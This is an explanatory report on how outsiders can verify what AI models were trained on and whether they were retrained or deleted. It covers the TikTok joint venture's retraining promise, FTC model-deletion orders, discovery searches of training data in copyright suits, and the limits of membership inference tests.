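TikTok uses a recommendation algorithm to select the stream of short videos each user sees. A 2024 US law required its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's US operations or see the app banned. Congress feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. The law also prohibited any continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the US business, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

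In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in the venture. It also kept the algorithm and licensed it to the venture, which avoided the need for Beijing to approve a sale (Gordon, 2026, *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*).

The venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data and to review source code continually with help from Oracle, the American software company that stores the venture's data. Both promises appear in *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, an announcement published by Silver Lake, one of the venture's investors. The promise to retrain is close to a training restriction because it concerns which data shape a model.

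ByteDance had already offered a similar code review under an earlier plan called Project Texas, also with Oracle as a partner, but Congress passed the 2024 law anyway. Earlier attempts to audit the app for security flaws had stalled because there was so much code, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

### Whether the reviewed code is the code in use

An inspector who has read a program's source code still has to confirm that the company runs that program. A program called a compiler usually translates source code into a file that the computer can run, and a company could show the inspector one version of the source and compile another.

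The usual solution has three steps:

1. The inspector keeps a copy of the exact source code reviewed.
2. The inspector compiles it independently, using the same compiler and settings as the company.
3. The inspector computes a cryptographic hash of the resulting file and compares it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice two different files never have the same one.

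If the hashes match, the company has installed the program that the inspector reviewed. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because compilers often insert harmless details such as the time of compilation. The company's engineers have to remove these differences before the comparison can work.

The inspector also needs a trustworthy way to get the hash from the server, since a dishonest company could report the expected one. Some servers have a security chip that records which software the machine loaded and signs the record with a key the company cannot extract. Alternatively, the inspector could control installation, so that servers accept only files the inspector has compiled.

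Even then, the program may behave differently later. Many large services fetch settings while they run, and changing a setting can switch a feature on without changing the code. Engineers also update the code constantly. In a letter to the venture, Senator Edward Markey (2026) imagined ByteDance hiding a malicious change inside an urgent security fix. The venture would then have to choose between leaving users exposed during a long review and installing code that nobody had properly checked.

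A lawsuit over the deal includes some evidence about which program Americans use. Two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former ByteDance employee are asking a court to make the government enforce the 2024 law. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026), they pointed out that Apple's app store gives the American app the same identification number as the app in Russia, Iraq and several other countries. Apple and Google both named a ByteDance subsidiary as its publisher.

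This suggests that Americans download the same app as people elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm. A service like TikTok can select videos on its servers, so two users with identical apps could receive recommendations from different models.

### Why reading the code says little about the weights

In a recommendation model, as in a language model, the code only specifies a calculation, and the result depends on the weights. Take a toy system that gives each video the score

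$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and shows the video with the highest score first. Here *x*₁ measures how well the video matches the user's interests, and *x*₂ is 1 if the video is about a protest and 0 otherwise. A cooking video has *x*₁ = 0.6, and a protest video has *x*₁ = 0.8.

| Weights | Cooking video | Protest video | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Protest |
| *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Cooking |

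The code is the same in both rows, so an inspector could read every line and not learn that the second system hides protest videos. In the toy system, the inspector could notice the −0.5 in the weights file, but in a real model the preference would be spread across many unlabelled weights.

An engineer who read the code of Volkswagen's cheating software could have worked out what it did, because it contained explicit instructions for recognising a test. A bias that a model learned from its training data is harder to find this way because it needs no such instructions.

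An inspector can record the hash of a weights file and later check whether the same file is still in use. But the inspector can't tell from a changed hash how much retraining took place, because even one tiny training step changes it. Inspectors also need other evidence to establish which data produced the weights, because the hash contains no information about that.

Code review is more useful for verifying a training restriction when it covers the software that trains the model. That software may filter out certain sources, and it specifies the error that training is meant to reduce. In the medical textbook case, an inspector might find a program written to load the pirated books. More often, the training program would load whatever folder an engineer named when starting it. An inspector could approve every line and still not know whether the folder contained the textbooks.

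The word "retrain" is also ambiguous because an announcement could truthfully use it for either of two methods. The venture could start from random weights and train only on American data, or it could start from ByteDance's weights and adjust them with American data, which is much cheaper but may leave much of what the model had learned in place.

Even training a new model from scratch would not completely remove ByteDance's influence, because records of what Americans watched depend on what the old algorithm showed them. If it had rarely shown videos on some subject, the records would contain few views of them, and the new model could learn to show them rarely too.

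### Oracle's stake in what it inspects

Oracle owns 15% of the venture and provides its cloud computing. Oracle executive Kenneth Glueck sits on the venture's seven-member board. Gordon valued the whole deal at roughly $14 billion, so Oracle's share would be worth about $2.1 billion.

Nobody could join Microsoft's committee straight from a job at Microsoft, and the Criminal Division's monitors must have no ties to the company they monitor. Oracle could not meet either standard, because it is one of the TikTok venture's owners. According to the announcement, the venture is responsible for reviewing its own code, and Oracle only assists.

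The stake does give Oracle good reasons to inspect carefully. Hidden code that sent Americans' data to China could ruin the business Oracle had just bought into and would hurt its own reputation for security. As the host, Oracle also has access to information that an outsider would struggle to get. If the retraining takes place on Oracle's computers, Oracle should be able to tell from its records when large training jobs ran and roughly how much computing they used.

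Oracle's stake is a bigger problem once Oracle finds a fault. It would want to fix the fault quietly, since it might lose its investment and a large customer if it told the government. The 2024 law also applies to companies that host a prohibited app, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user, so Oracle could be liable if the authorities decided that ByteDance still controlled the algorithm. An inspector in this position may be good at finding faults, but if it reports none, that is weak evidence that none exist.

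Other parts of the arrangement are more independent. The announcement promised that outside cybersecurity experts would audit and certify the venture's privacy and security programme. Such an audit can establish whether the venture controls access to its data, but would not normally determine how the algorithm was trained. Raul Fernandez, who chairs the board's security committee, is an independent director. The other member the announcement named, David Scott, is an executive at MGX, an Emirati investment fund that also owns 15% of the venture.

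### Markey's questions

On 29 May 2026, Markey sent detailed questions to the venture and Oracle. He had opposed the 2024 law as rushed, but he thought the risk of Chinese influence was real and doubted that the promised safeguards would deal with it.

His letter to the venture drew on a 2024 court declaration by David Newman, a Justice Department official who had argued against relying on code review. TikTok's algorithms had an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle thought a review would take three years, which works out to about 2.7 million lines per working day. AI models have since become much better at reading code, so the estimate may be out of date. Better models do less to answer Newman's other objection. The same code can promote a popular singer or a government's message, and he argued that reviewing it could not establish whether TikTok would use its features for "benign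 commercial ends, not malicious ones".

Markey asked whether the venture had finished reviewing the original code and how it would handle updates. He asked which models the venture would retrain, whether these included the core recommendation system, which user data it would use and when the new models would go into service. He also asked whether ByteDance or the venture would design, train and adjust each licensed model. The answers would largely settle what "retrain" meant.

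In his letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) asked whether its employees would review code themselves, and whether Oracle would retrain the algorithm or check that the venture had done so. He wrote that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. He asked both companies to reply by 18 June and to provide copies of their agreements.

### Evidence that retraining took place

The venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, had already told the White House in a letter dated 6 March that the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm on American data. This suggests that work was under way, but not that any retrained model was in use.

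The letter mattered because a separate law banned TikTok from federal government devices. In July the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the ban no longer covered the American app. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, reasoned partly that ByteDance had not "developed" the current version because the venture was revising its most important component. In the opinion's opening summary, the office went further, stating that the venture "has revised" the algorithm.

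The opinion supported this only with Tirol's letter. It cited no retrained model, no date when one entered service and no outside check. PwC also based its opinion of Facebook's privacy programme on management's assertions, but it at least tested the controls. The Office of Legal Counsel was answering a legal question and did not claim to be a technical inspector.

The lawsuit, by contrast, alleged that the American and global businesses still shared machine-learning models, and that the venture had too few engineers to maintain the app without ByteDance's staff. TikTok itself told a court in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn the code. The anonymous former employee may well have seen how the businesses worked together, but he had lost his job and held ByteDance shares whose value he believed the deal had reduced. These are allegations, and shared models in March would not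 rule out retraining later.

In August the White House budget office withdrew its instructions for enforcing the device ban. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) relied on the July opinion and told agencies they could use TikTok on government devices.

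## Orders to delete AI models and the data behind them

Model deletion orders, also called algorithmic disgorgement, require a company to destroy an AI model. They began with the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica in 2019, and the legal scholar Christina Lee counted at least nine later FTC settlements that used the remedy in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025). Regulators tend to rely on the company's own statement that it has complied, although they usually require someone to swear to it. Similarly, when the White House let federal agencies use TikTok again, the evidence that its algorithm was being retrained was a letter from the new operator's lawyer.

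### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica covered the data from Kogan's app and any work product that came from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days from the order's effective date to delete all this, and 30 days to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with, and the FTC could demand its computers and passwords.

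These terms were strict, but little of the company remained to carry them out. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The ten-day period for any data the British regulator still held would start only when the regulator returned it.

The 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, set the pattern for later orders. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defined "affected work product" as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users, including pictures of their faces. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete the affected work product and any numerical descriptions of faces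 it had computed without users' consent. It had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

The words "in part" make this definition very broad. There is no minimum, so one user's photo in a training set of millions would be enough to require deleting the model. It is less clear whether the definition covers a new model that was trained on the outputs of such a model but never processed the photos.

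Everalbum's sworn statement had to describe anything the company was keeping for legal reasons, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but the order did not require a list of the models it had destroyed. The company had to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance, and the FTC could demand them on ten days' notice. But without an inventory made before the deletion, the FTC would have had trouble telling whether Everalbum had destroyed all the affected models or only most of them.

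WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled with the FTC in March 2022 over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected children's data without their parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy its affected work product within 90 days and provide a sworn statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). WW also had to tell the FTC how many accounts it had sent the required notices to, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The FTC could at least compare that number with the company's own user records.

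In December 2023, the FTC accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of unfairly using a facial recognition system that it had obtained from another company. HIPAA Journal reported that Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos within 45 days and, within 60 days, tell any third parties that had received them to do the same. The order also covered models derived from the images. Lee noted that these might not include the model at the centre of the complaint, so Rite Aid could have fully complied while the original system remained in use elsewhere.

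| Order | Deadline | Proof | Outside check on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | 10 days | Sworn statement within 30 days | None required |
| Everalbum (2021) | 90 days for models | Sworn statement | None required |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | 90 days for models | Sworn statement | None required |
| Rite Aid (2024) | 45 days for photos and videos | Chief executive's annual certificate of compliance with the order | None, though an outside assessor reviewed data security |

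The FTC made Rite Aid pay for an outside assessor, but it said the assessor would review the company's information security programme, which concerns how well Rite Aid protects the data it has.

### Clarifai and the OkCupid photos

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the facial-recognition company Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to say he had realised that OkCupid must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with users' locations and demographic details, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. Clarifai paid nothing, and the companies signed no contract and set no limits on how Clarifai could use the data. The FTC alleged that OkCupid agreed because its founders had invested in Clarifai.

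OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. After the *New York Times* reported on the photos in 2019, OkCupid told users that it had not released their information to Clarifai. The FTC opened an investigation and had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information.

On 30 March 2026, the agency filed a proposed settlement of the case with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would prohibit both companies for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle OkCupid users' data. They would have to submit a sworn compliance report after one year and produce documents on request. They would not have to delete anything or get the photos back. They would also pay no fine, because the FTC has no authority to impose penalties for this kind of violation.

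The order required nothing of Clarifai, which was not a defendant and was not accused of wrongdoing by the FTC. The settlement therefore did not cover any model trained on the photos.

Clarifai deleted the data anyway, by its own account, and it made two separate statements about this in April. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) gives the details:

- On 7 April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data. Reuters saw the document.
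- On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative who had criticised the settlement, that it had deleted any models trained on the data. It also told her office that it had not shared the data with third parties. Reuters learned this from her office.

As Reuters described it, the certificate sent to the FTC covered the deletion of files, while the claim about models was made to a member of Congress. It is a crime in the United States to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something important, but the same law covers only some statements to Congress, mainly those in official inquiries. It may well not cover an answer to one representative's office. The claim about models mattered more for facial recognition, but it was probably backed by a weaker threat of prosecution.

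The wording also leaves gaps. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but did not say whether it had shared the models, which customers might have copied or built upon. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company knows whether derived models survive elsewhere. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, so "any models" could mean anything from one abandoned prototype to twenty current products.

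To delete every such model, Clarifai also had to know which ones had used the photos, more than eleven years after the transfer. If an engineer built a model in 2017 by adjusting a 2015 model trained on the photos, the newer model would also have learned from them, even if its own training folder never contained them. Clarifai may have kept careful records of this, but none are public. This isn't evidence that Clarifai lied, and it did more than the settlement required, but a careless deletion would have produced the same two statements as an honest, thorough one.

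### Grok and the pirated books

Two other recent cases also produced promises to delete data, and in both the promise concerned files.

In August 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises the social network X for the European Union, went to the Irish High Court over the training of X's chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of European users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (*The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). On 4 September the court struck out the case after X made the undertaking permanent. The Journal reported that X had to delete the posts it had collected during those months to develop and train Grok.

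A company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks being in contempt. But deleting the posts would not change a version of Grok that had already trained on them. The undertaking has no end date, and it did not settle the wider question of whether X may train on Europeans' posts. The regulator opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

The second case is the closest real parallel to the medical textbook example. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after it downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was lawful fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The $1.5 billion settlement followed that distinction. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, according to the Authors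 Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), but it does not have to destroy a model.

Anthropic also stated that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic used only internally. An outsider would find it hard to test the statement by asking Claude to recite a book, because Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books, and a model could have learned the same passage from a lawful copy.

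The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the parties arranged for an administrator to handle claims on 482,460 books, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and for a special master to resolve disputes between people claiming payment for the same book. The Authors Guild's account of the destruction terms mentions no one with a comparable job of checking that the files were destroyed.

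Authors can still go to court to enforce the settlement, and they kept the right to sue over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. But they gave up claims about past copying of the listed books. An author who later found evidence that a model had trained on a pirated copy would have little to gain by pursuing it, unless the model also reproduced the book.

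Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has destroyed the files. The deadline was 30 days after final judgment, according to *Copyright settlement gets final court approval*, a post on the personal blog jitendra.co, which would make it 19 August. The files might still lawfully exist, because any legal duty to preserve evidence overrides the duty to destroy them, and about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). By early September there were also three appeals, two from law firms that wanted a share of the fees and one from an author who objected to the settlement itself.

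### Why companies certify their own deletions

The FTC's orders do not explain why they rely on sworn statements, but their terms suggest several reasons.

Cost is one problem. The typical monitorship that Gallo and colleagues described costs at least $30 million, 20 times what WW paid in penalties. Everalbum paid no penalty, and Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* noted that the company would owe one only if it broke the order. A narrow check on deletion would be much cheaper than a full monitorship, but a small company could still struggle to pay for it.

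The FTC can also check compliance itself. Under the Everalbum order, it could demand records, interview staff who agreed to talk and even pose as a customer. In effect, the agency accepts the certificate but can investigate if something looks wrong. This works well enough when there is a complaint or a leak, but outsiders have little reason to suspect anything when a company quietly runs a model on its own servers.

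Deletion is also hard to inspect. An outsider who arrives afterwards has no files to examine, and searching ten storage systems does not rule out a copy on an eleventh. The company knows where its copies are, so it is natural to put the burden of confirming deletion on the company. An outsider could contribute much more by arriving before the deletion, listing the files and watching the company delete them.

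The strongest deterrent to a false certificate is probably that the person who signs it can go to prison for perjury, for up to five years under federal law, and usually has little to gain personally from saving a model. The company would also have to rely on the silence of every engineer who knows about the surviving copy, and some of them will eventually leave.

For the company itself the threat can be weaker. Suppose that secretly keeping a model is worth *B*, that the chance of discovery is *p* and that the penalty is *F*. Cheating is a bad bet only if

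$$pF > B.$$

If the model is worth $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter a violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC order is a little over $50,000 for each day the violation continues, so it would take about ten years to reach that figure. Penalties deter even less when a company has no money. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, and Rite Aid was going through bankruptcy when it settled.

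Perjury law also doesn't punish honest mistakes. A chief executive who signs a sworn statement because the engineers said everything was deleted has committed no crime, even if a copy of the weights is still in a backup. At a large AI developer with many teams and many versions of each model, such a mistake is probably more likely than a lie. A sworn statement could be more useful if it had to list the models, the systems searched and the people who searched them. The FTC could then check specific items, and the signer would have to ask better questions.

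### When destroying a model is a fitting remedy

Supporters of model deletion start from the old principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. If a company trains a model on unlawful data and then deletes only the data, it keeps most of what it wanted. The legal scholar Tiffany Li called the trace that data leave in a model an "algorithmic shadow". Developers who could lose the whole model should also be more careful about what they collect.

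The main objection, which Daniel Wilf-Townsend made in *The Deletion Remedy*, is that the loss can be far out of proportion to the wrong. For example, at 400,000 tokens each, the 5,000 medical textbooks come to 2 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a training set of 10 trillion. Everalbum's definition would still require the developer to destroy the whole model, including everything it had learned from the other 99.98%.

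A minimum share would avoid this result, but it would encourage developers to add lawful text until an unlawful dataset fell below the threshold. Share is also a poor measure of value, since a small collection of expert medical writing may contribute far more to a model's medical skill than its size suggests.

Lee is sceptical for a different reason. She separates orders that respond to how a company obtained its data from orders that, like a product recall, respond to harm a model causes in use. She argues that both kinds can miss the party at fault, because AI systems combine models and data from many companies. An order may barely affect the wrongdoer while hurting customers who built products on the model. She also points out that a developer that had obeyed the law might have bought similar data and ended up with much the same model.

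The OkCupid case fits her argument fairly well. OkCupid broke its promise to users, but under the settlement it paid no money and gave up no model. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, yet Clarifai says it destroyed its models. But Clarifai had asked for the photos and benefited from them for years, and the people in those photos had good reason to want the models gone, whoever was to blame.

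Lee wants courts to have a wider choice of remedies and to match the remedy to the harm. That seems right for a general-purpose model with a trace of unlawful data, where machine unlearning or payment might be fairer than destruction. Destruction makes more sense for a face-recognition model trained mostly on photos that people never agreed to share. Scholars also tend to overlook that destruction is easier to verify than unlearning, because a monitor has to look for files but does not have to establish what a model has learned.

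## Auditing what a model was trained on

Copyright lawsuits have given outsiders their closest look at AI developers' training data. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant evidence during a stage called discovery, and a developer may have to let its opponents search the data. Such a search provides far better evidence than a sworn deletion certificate. The searchers are also less likely to be captured by the developer, because they work for the other side.

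A search like this could support a claim that certain material was excluded from training, but the inspector has to search the data well and know that the model trained on those data and nothing else. Lawyers have made good progress on searching.

### Midjourney's full copy

Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney, the maker of an image generator. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure that the two sides had agreed on, which PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarises:

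1. Midjourney identifies every storage location holding the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It confirms in writing that these locations hold all of the data.
2. It copies everything into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy includes captions, metadata and any embeddings Midjourney kept. (An embedding is a list of numbers that describes an image, and similar images have similar lists.)
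3. It provides a manifest of the data and a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that it left nothing out. A named person signs the declaration, and the studios can question that person under oath.

With a full copy, the experts can run any search as often as they like without Midjourney watching. The first step is the weak point because, although the studios can compare the manifest with the copy, neither would reveal a storage location that Midjourney forgot or hid. The main protection against that is questioning the person who signed.

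In an earlier case brought by artists, Midjourney objected to handing over all its datasets because they ran to petabytes, each supposedly equal to 500 billion pages of text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025) reports that the company wanted to limit the artists to the two datasets named in their complaint. Fifteen months later, Midjourney agreed to copy everything for the studios, who are sharing the cost, so size alone is a poor reason to refuse a monitor access to the data.

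### Searching in a locked room

Other developers have kept their data on their own premises. Futurism reported that representatives of authors suing OpenAI could view its training data only in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters. The computer there was not connected to the internet or any other network, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

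The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025) sets rules for inspecting Microsoft's data that are detailed enough for a monitor to copy. The publishers' experts give five days' notice and work on a secured laptop with search tools. They can add their own software with Microsoft's approval, which it may not unreasonably withhold. With notice, they can leave searches running day and night.

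The experts may not copy any training data into their notes, but they may record the number of hits, file sizes and match scores. If they want an extract for a court filing, they save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers, and Microsoft has seven business days to produce the extract or object. Microsoft may watch the experts from outside the room, but only to make sure they aren't copying the data. These rules protect Microsoft's secrets without weakening the search much.

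The order covers only data used in post-training, the later stages of training. Microsoft said it had no part in the other stages, and the publishers reserved the right to dispute this. Even a perfect search of that laptop could not establish whether OpenAI's models had been trained on the publishers' articles in earlier stages.

OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers, running on hardware that wasn't the publishers' own. On 14 November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace their articles, Notebookcheck reported. OpenAI disputed this account, and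 the publishers did not accuse it of erasing the results deliberately. A monitor could avoid this problem by keeping its results on its own equipment.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed for two years that it already had tools to search its training data for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The accusation followed an OpenAI employee's testimony under oath, which the publishers thought contradicted the company's earlier statements, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Most of the testimony is blacked out in the court documents, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which originally appeared in the *Times*, one of the publishers. This remains one side's allegation,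 but a monitor would still be sensible to ask early on which search tools the developer's own staff use.

### Incomplete lists

When a developer searches its own training data, a court may struggle to check the results. In one case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data for its AI. A federal judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge could tell that the list was implausible but not what was missing from it. In January 2025, a magistrate judge had already faulted Meta for "hopelessly vague" answers about what its search of the training data had found, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Rejects Meta's 'False Dichotomy,' Faults Some AI Discovery* (2025).

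On or about 13 July 2023 Meta deleted nine terabytes of data that it had acquired from shadow libraries, which are online collections of pirated books and papers. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to explain how it had acquired the deleted data, name everyone who approved certain downloads, and say what it did with downloaded works that it never used for training, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Nobody can search deleted files, but it may still be possible to learn roughly what they contained from download records and the people involved.

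A different problem arose when artists demanded more of Google's datasets. Google replied that all but one of them "were never even used to train models at issue in the case", according to Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit*. That may well be true, since developers collect a lot of data they never use. But the artists could not confirm it by reading the datasets. They would need records of which data went into which model.

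### Public summaries

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required a summary for AI systems released in 2022 or later and offered to the public in the state. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. It does not have to list individual works. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems under a few broad sources, such as public material and data from partners.

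The law may not survive in its present form. xAI, the developer of Grok, argues that the law violates freedom of speech and would expose trade secrets. In March 2026, a judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and an appeals court heard the company's appeal in November.

The European Union's AI Act also requires a summary, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The template is more specific than the Californian law. Developers use it to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much they took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A medical publisher could look for its own website on that list, but it could not tell from the summary whether a particular textbook was in the data.

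The developer writes both kinds of summary, and neither law requires an outsider to check them against the data before publication. A monitor with access to the data could check them. If a summary named a source missing from the data the developer had shown, the monitor would have good reason to ask for more.

### How many records to check

Suppose a monitor does get access to a complete training corpus, the whole collection of text that a model learned from. One option is to draw records at random and check each one. If a fraction *p* of the records is prohibited, the chance that *n* independent draws find at least one is

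$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

In the medical textbook case, the corpus has 10 trillion tokens, or 5 billion records of 2,000 tokens each. The 5,000 pirated textbooks make up a million of those records.

| Prohibited material | Share of records | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding any |
|---|---|---|
| A common problem | 1 in 100 | 299 |
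| All 5,000 textbooks | 1 in 5,000 | About 15,000 |
| A rare problem | 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| A single textbook | 1 in 25 million | About 75 million |

Randomly sampling records works fairly well for detecting the full set of textbooks. The assessor who sampled 25 whole datasets had little chance of including the one with the textbooks. Drawing 15,000 records from across all the datasets raises the chance of finding a textbook page to 95%, as long as the checker can recognise one. If the checker recognises only half of such pages, the assessor has to draw twice as many records to have the same chance.

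Finding no prohibited records in 15,000 draws supports only the claim that they make up less than about one in 5,000 records in the corpus. It does not establish that the corpus contains none, so a restriction that allows no prohibited data at all needs a different method.

Samples designed to measure how common something is are much too small to find rare records. In the Disney case, the parties agreed to sample 385 records for each cartoon or film character to study what Midjourney's users had generated, according to Twigger's *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*. That is the standard sample size for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence. But a sample of 385 would have only a 0.04% chance of including a record that occurs once in a million. The studios can also request specific items that the sample missed, according to ACEDS's *Disney v Midjourney When the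 Gen AI Output Is the Evidence*.

### Searching for the exact text

A monitor who has the prohibited books does not need to sample, because a computer can compare them with the whole corpus. Comparing entire files would fail if the developer had changed even one character, so it is better to compare short passages. The monitor's software hashes every run of 50 consecutive tokens in the books and stores the hashes. It then hashes every 50-token run in the corpus and checks whether each hash is in the stored list.

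A single computer reading a gigabyte per second could search the 40-terabyte corpus for matches in about 11 hours. Scanning errors break some matches, but a textbook of 400,000 tokens has nearly that many overlapping runs of tokens, and a few surviving matches are enough to flag the textbook. Some matches will be innocent, such as those in a lawful article that quotes the textbook.

Exact matching misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. It also works badly for images, because cropping or resizing a picture changes the file. Embeddings can find near-copies, but someone has to decide how similar two items must be to count as a match. If the developer has deleted the only copy of some patient records, the monitor can still search for them as long as someone kept their hashes.

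Neither sampling nor matching helps if the developer gives the auditor the wrong corpus. An 11-hour search might find no textbooks because they were in a folder that nobody copied, or because the developer provided the data for a different version of the model.

### Testing the model itself

Membership inference is meant to avoid this problem by testing the model instead of the corpus. It is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Training reduces a model's prediction error on the text it learns from, so an unusually low error on a passage suggests that the model was trained on it.

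Some passages are easy to predict anyway, so the better tests compare the model with a similar one that did not train on the passage. A simple score for a passage *x* is

$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L(x),$$

where *L* is the error of the model under test and *L*<sub>ref</sub> is the error of the comparison model. The tester decides that *x* was in the training data if the score is above some threshold.

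A low threshold produces many false positives, or passages that the test wrongly flags. Suppose a developer used 100 of the 5,000 textbooks, and the test catches 20% of the books that were used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 20 books correctly and 49 wrongly, so the developer would have used fewer than a third of the flagged books. If the developer had used none of the books, the test would still flag about 50.

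### Does membership inference work on language models?

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that seemed able to tell whether a passage was in a model's training data. The test uses only the tokens in the passage to which the model assigned the lowest probability. On Wikipedia articles about events from before and after the models were trained, it did clearly better than guessing.

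*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such attacks could distinguish passages used to train the Pythia models, whose training data are public, from unused passages from the same sources. In most tests, the attacks did barely better than guessing. One reason was that most passages appear only once or a few times in training, among billions of others, so each has little effect on the model.

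The earlier success came largely from the choice of articles. Articles about new events mention new dates and names, so a program can separate them from old articles without consulting any model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr built such programs in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), and the programs beat the published tests on the datasets used to evaluate those tests. Those datasets therefore could not show whether a test detected training or just differences between old and new text.

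Stronger tests have since made the method work somewhat better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models with up to a billion weights. In realistic conditions, their tests still ranked a training passage above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many verdicts on individual passages were no more reliable than a coin flip because they depended on chance differences between training runs. This evidence is too weak for a monitor to accuse a developer over a single book.

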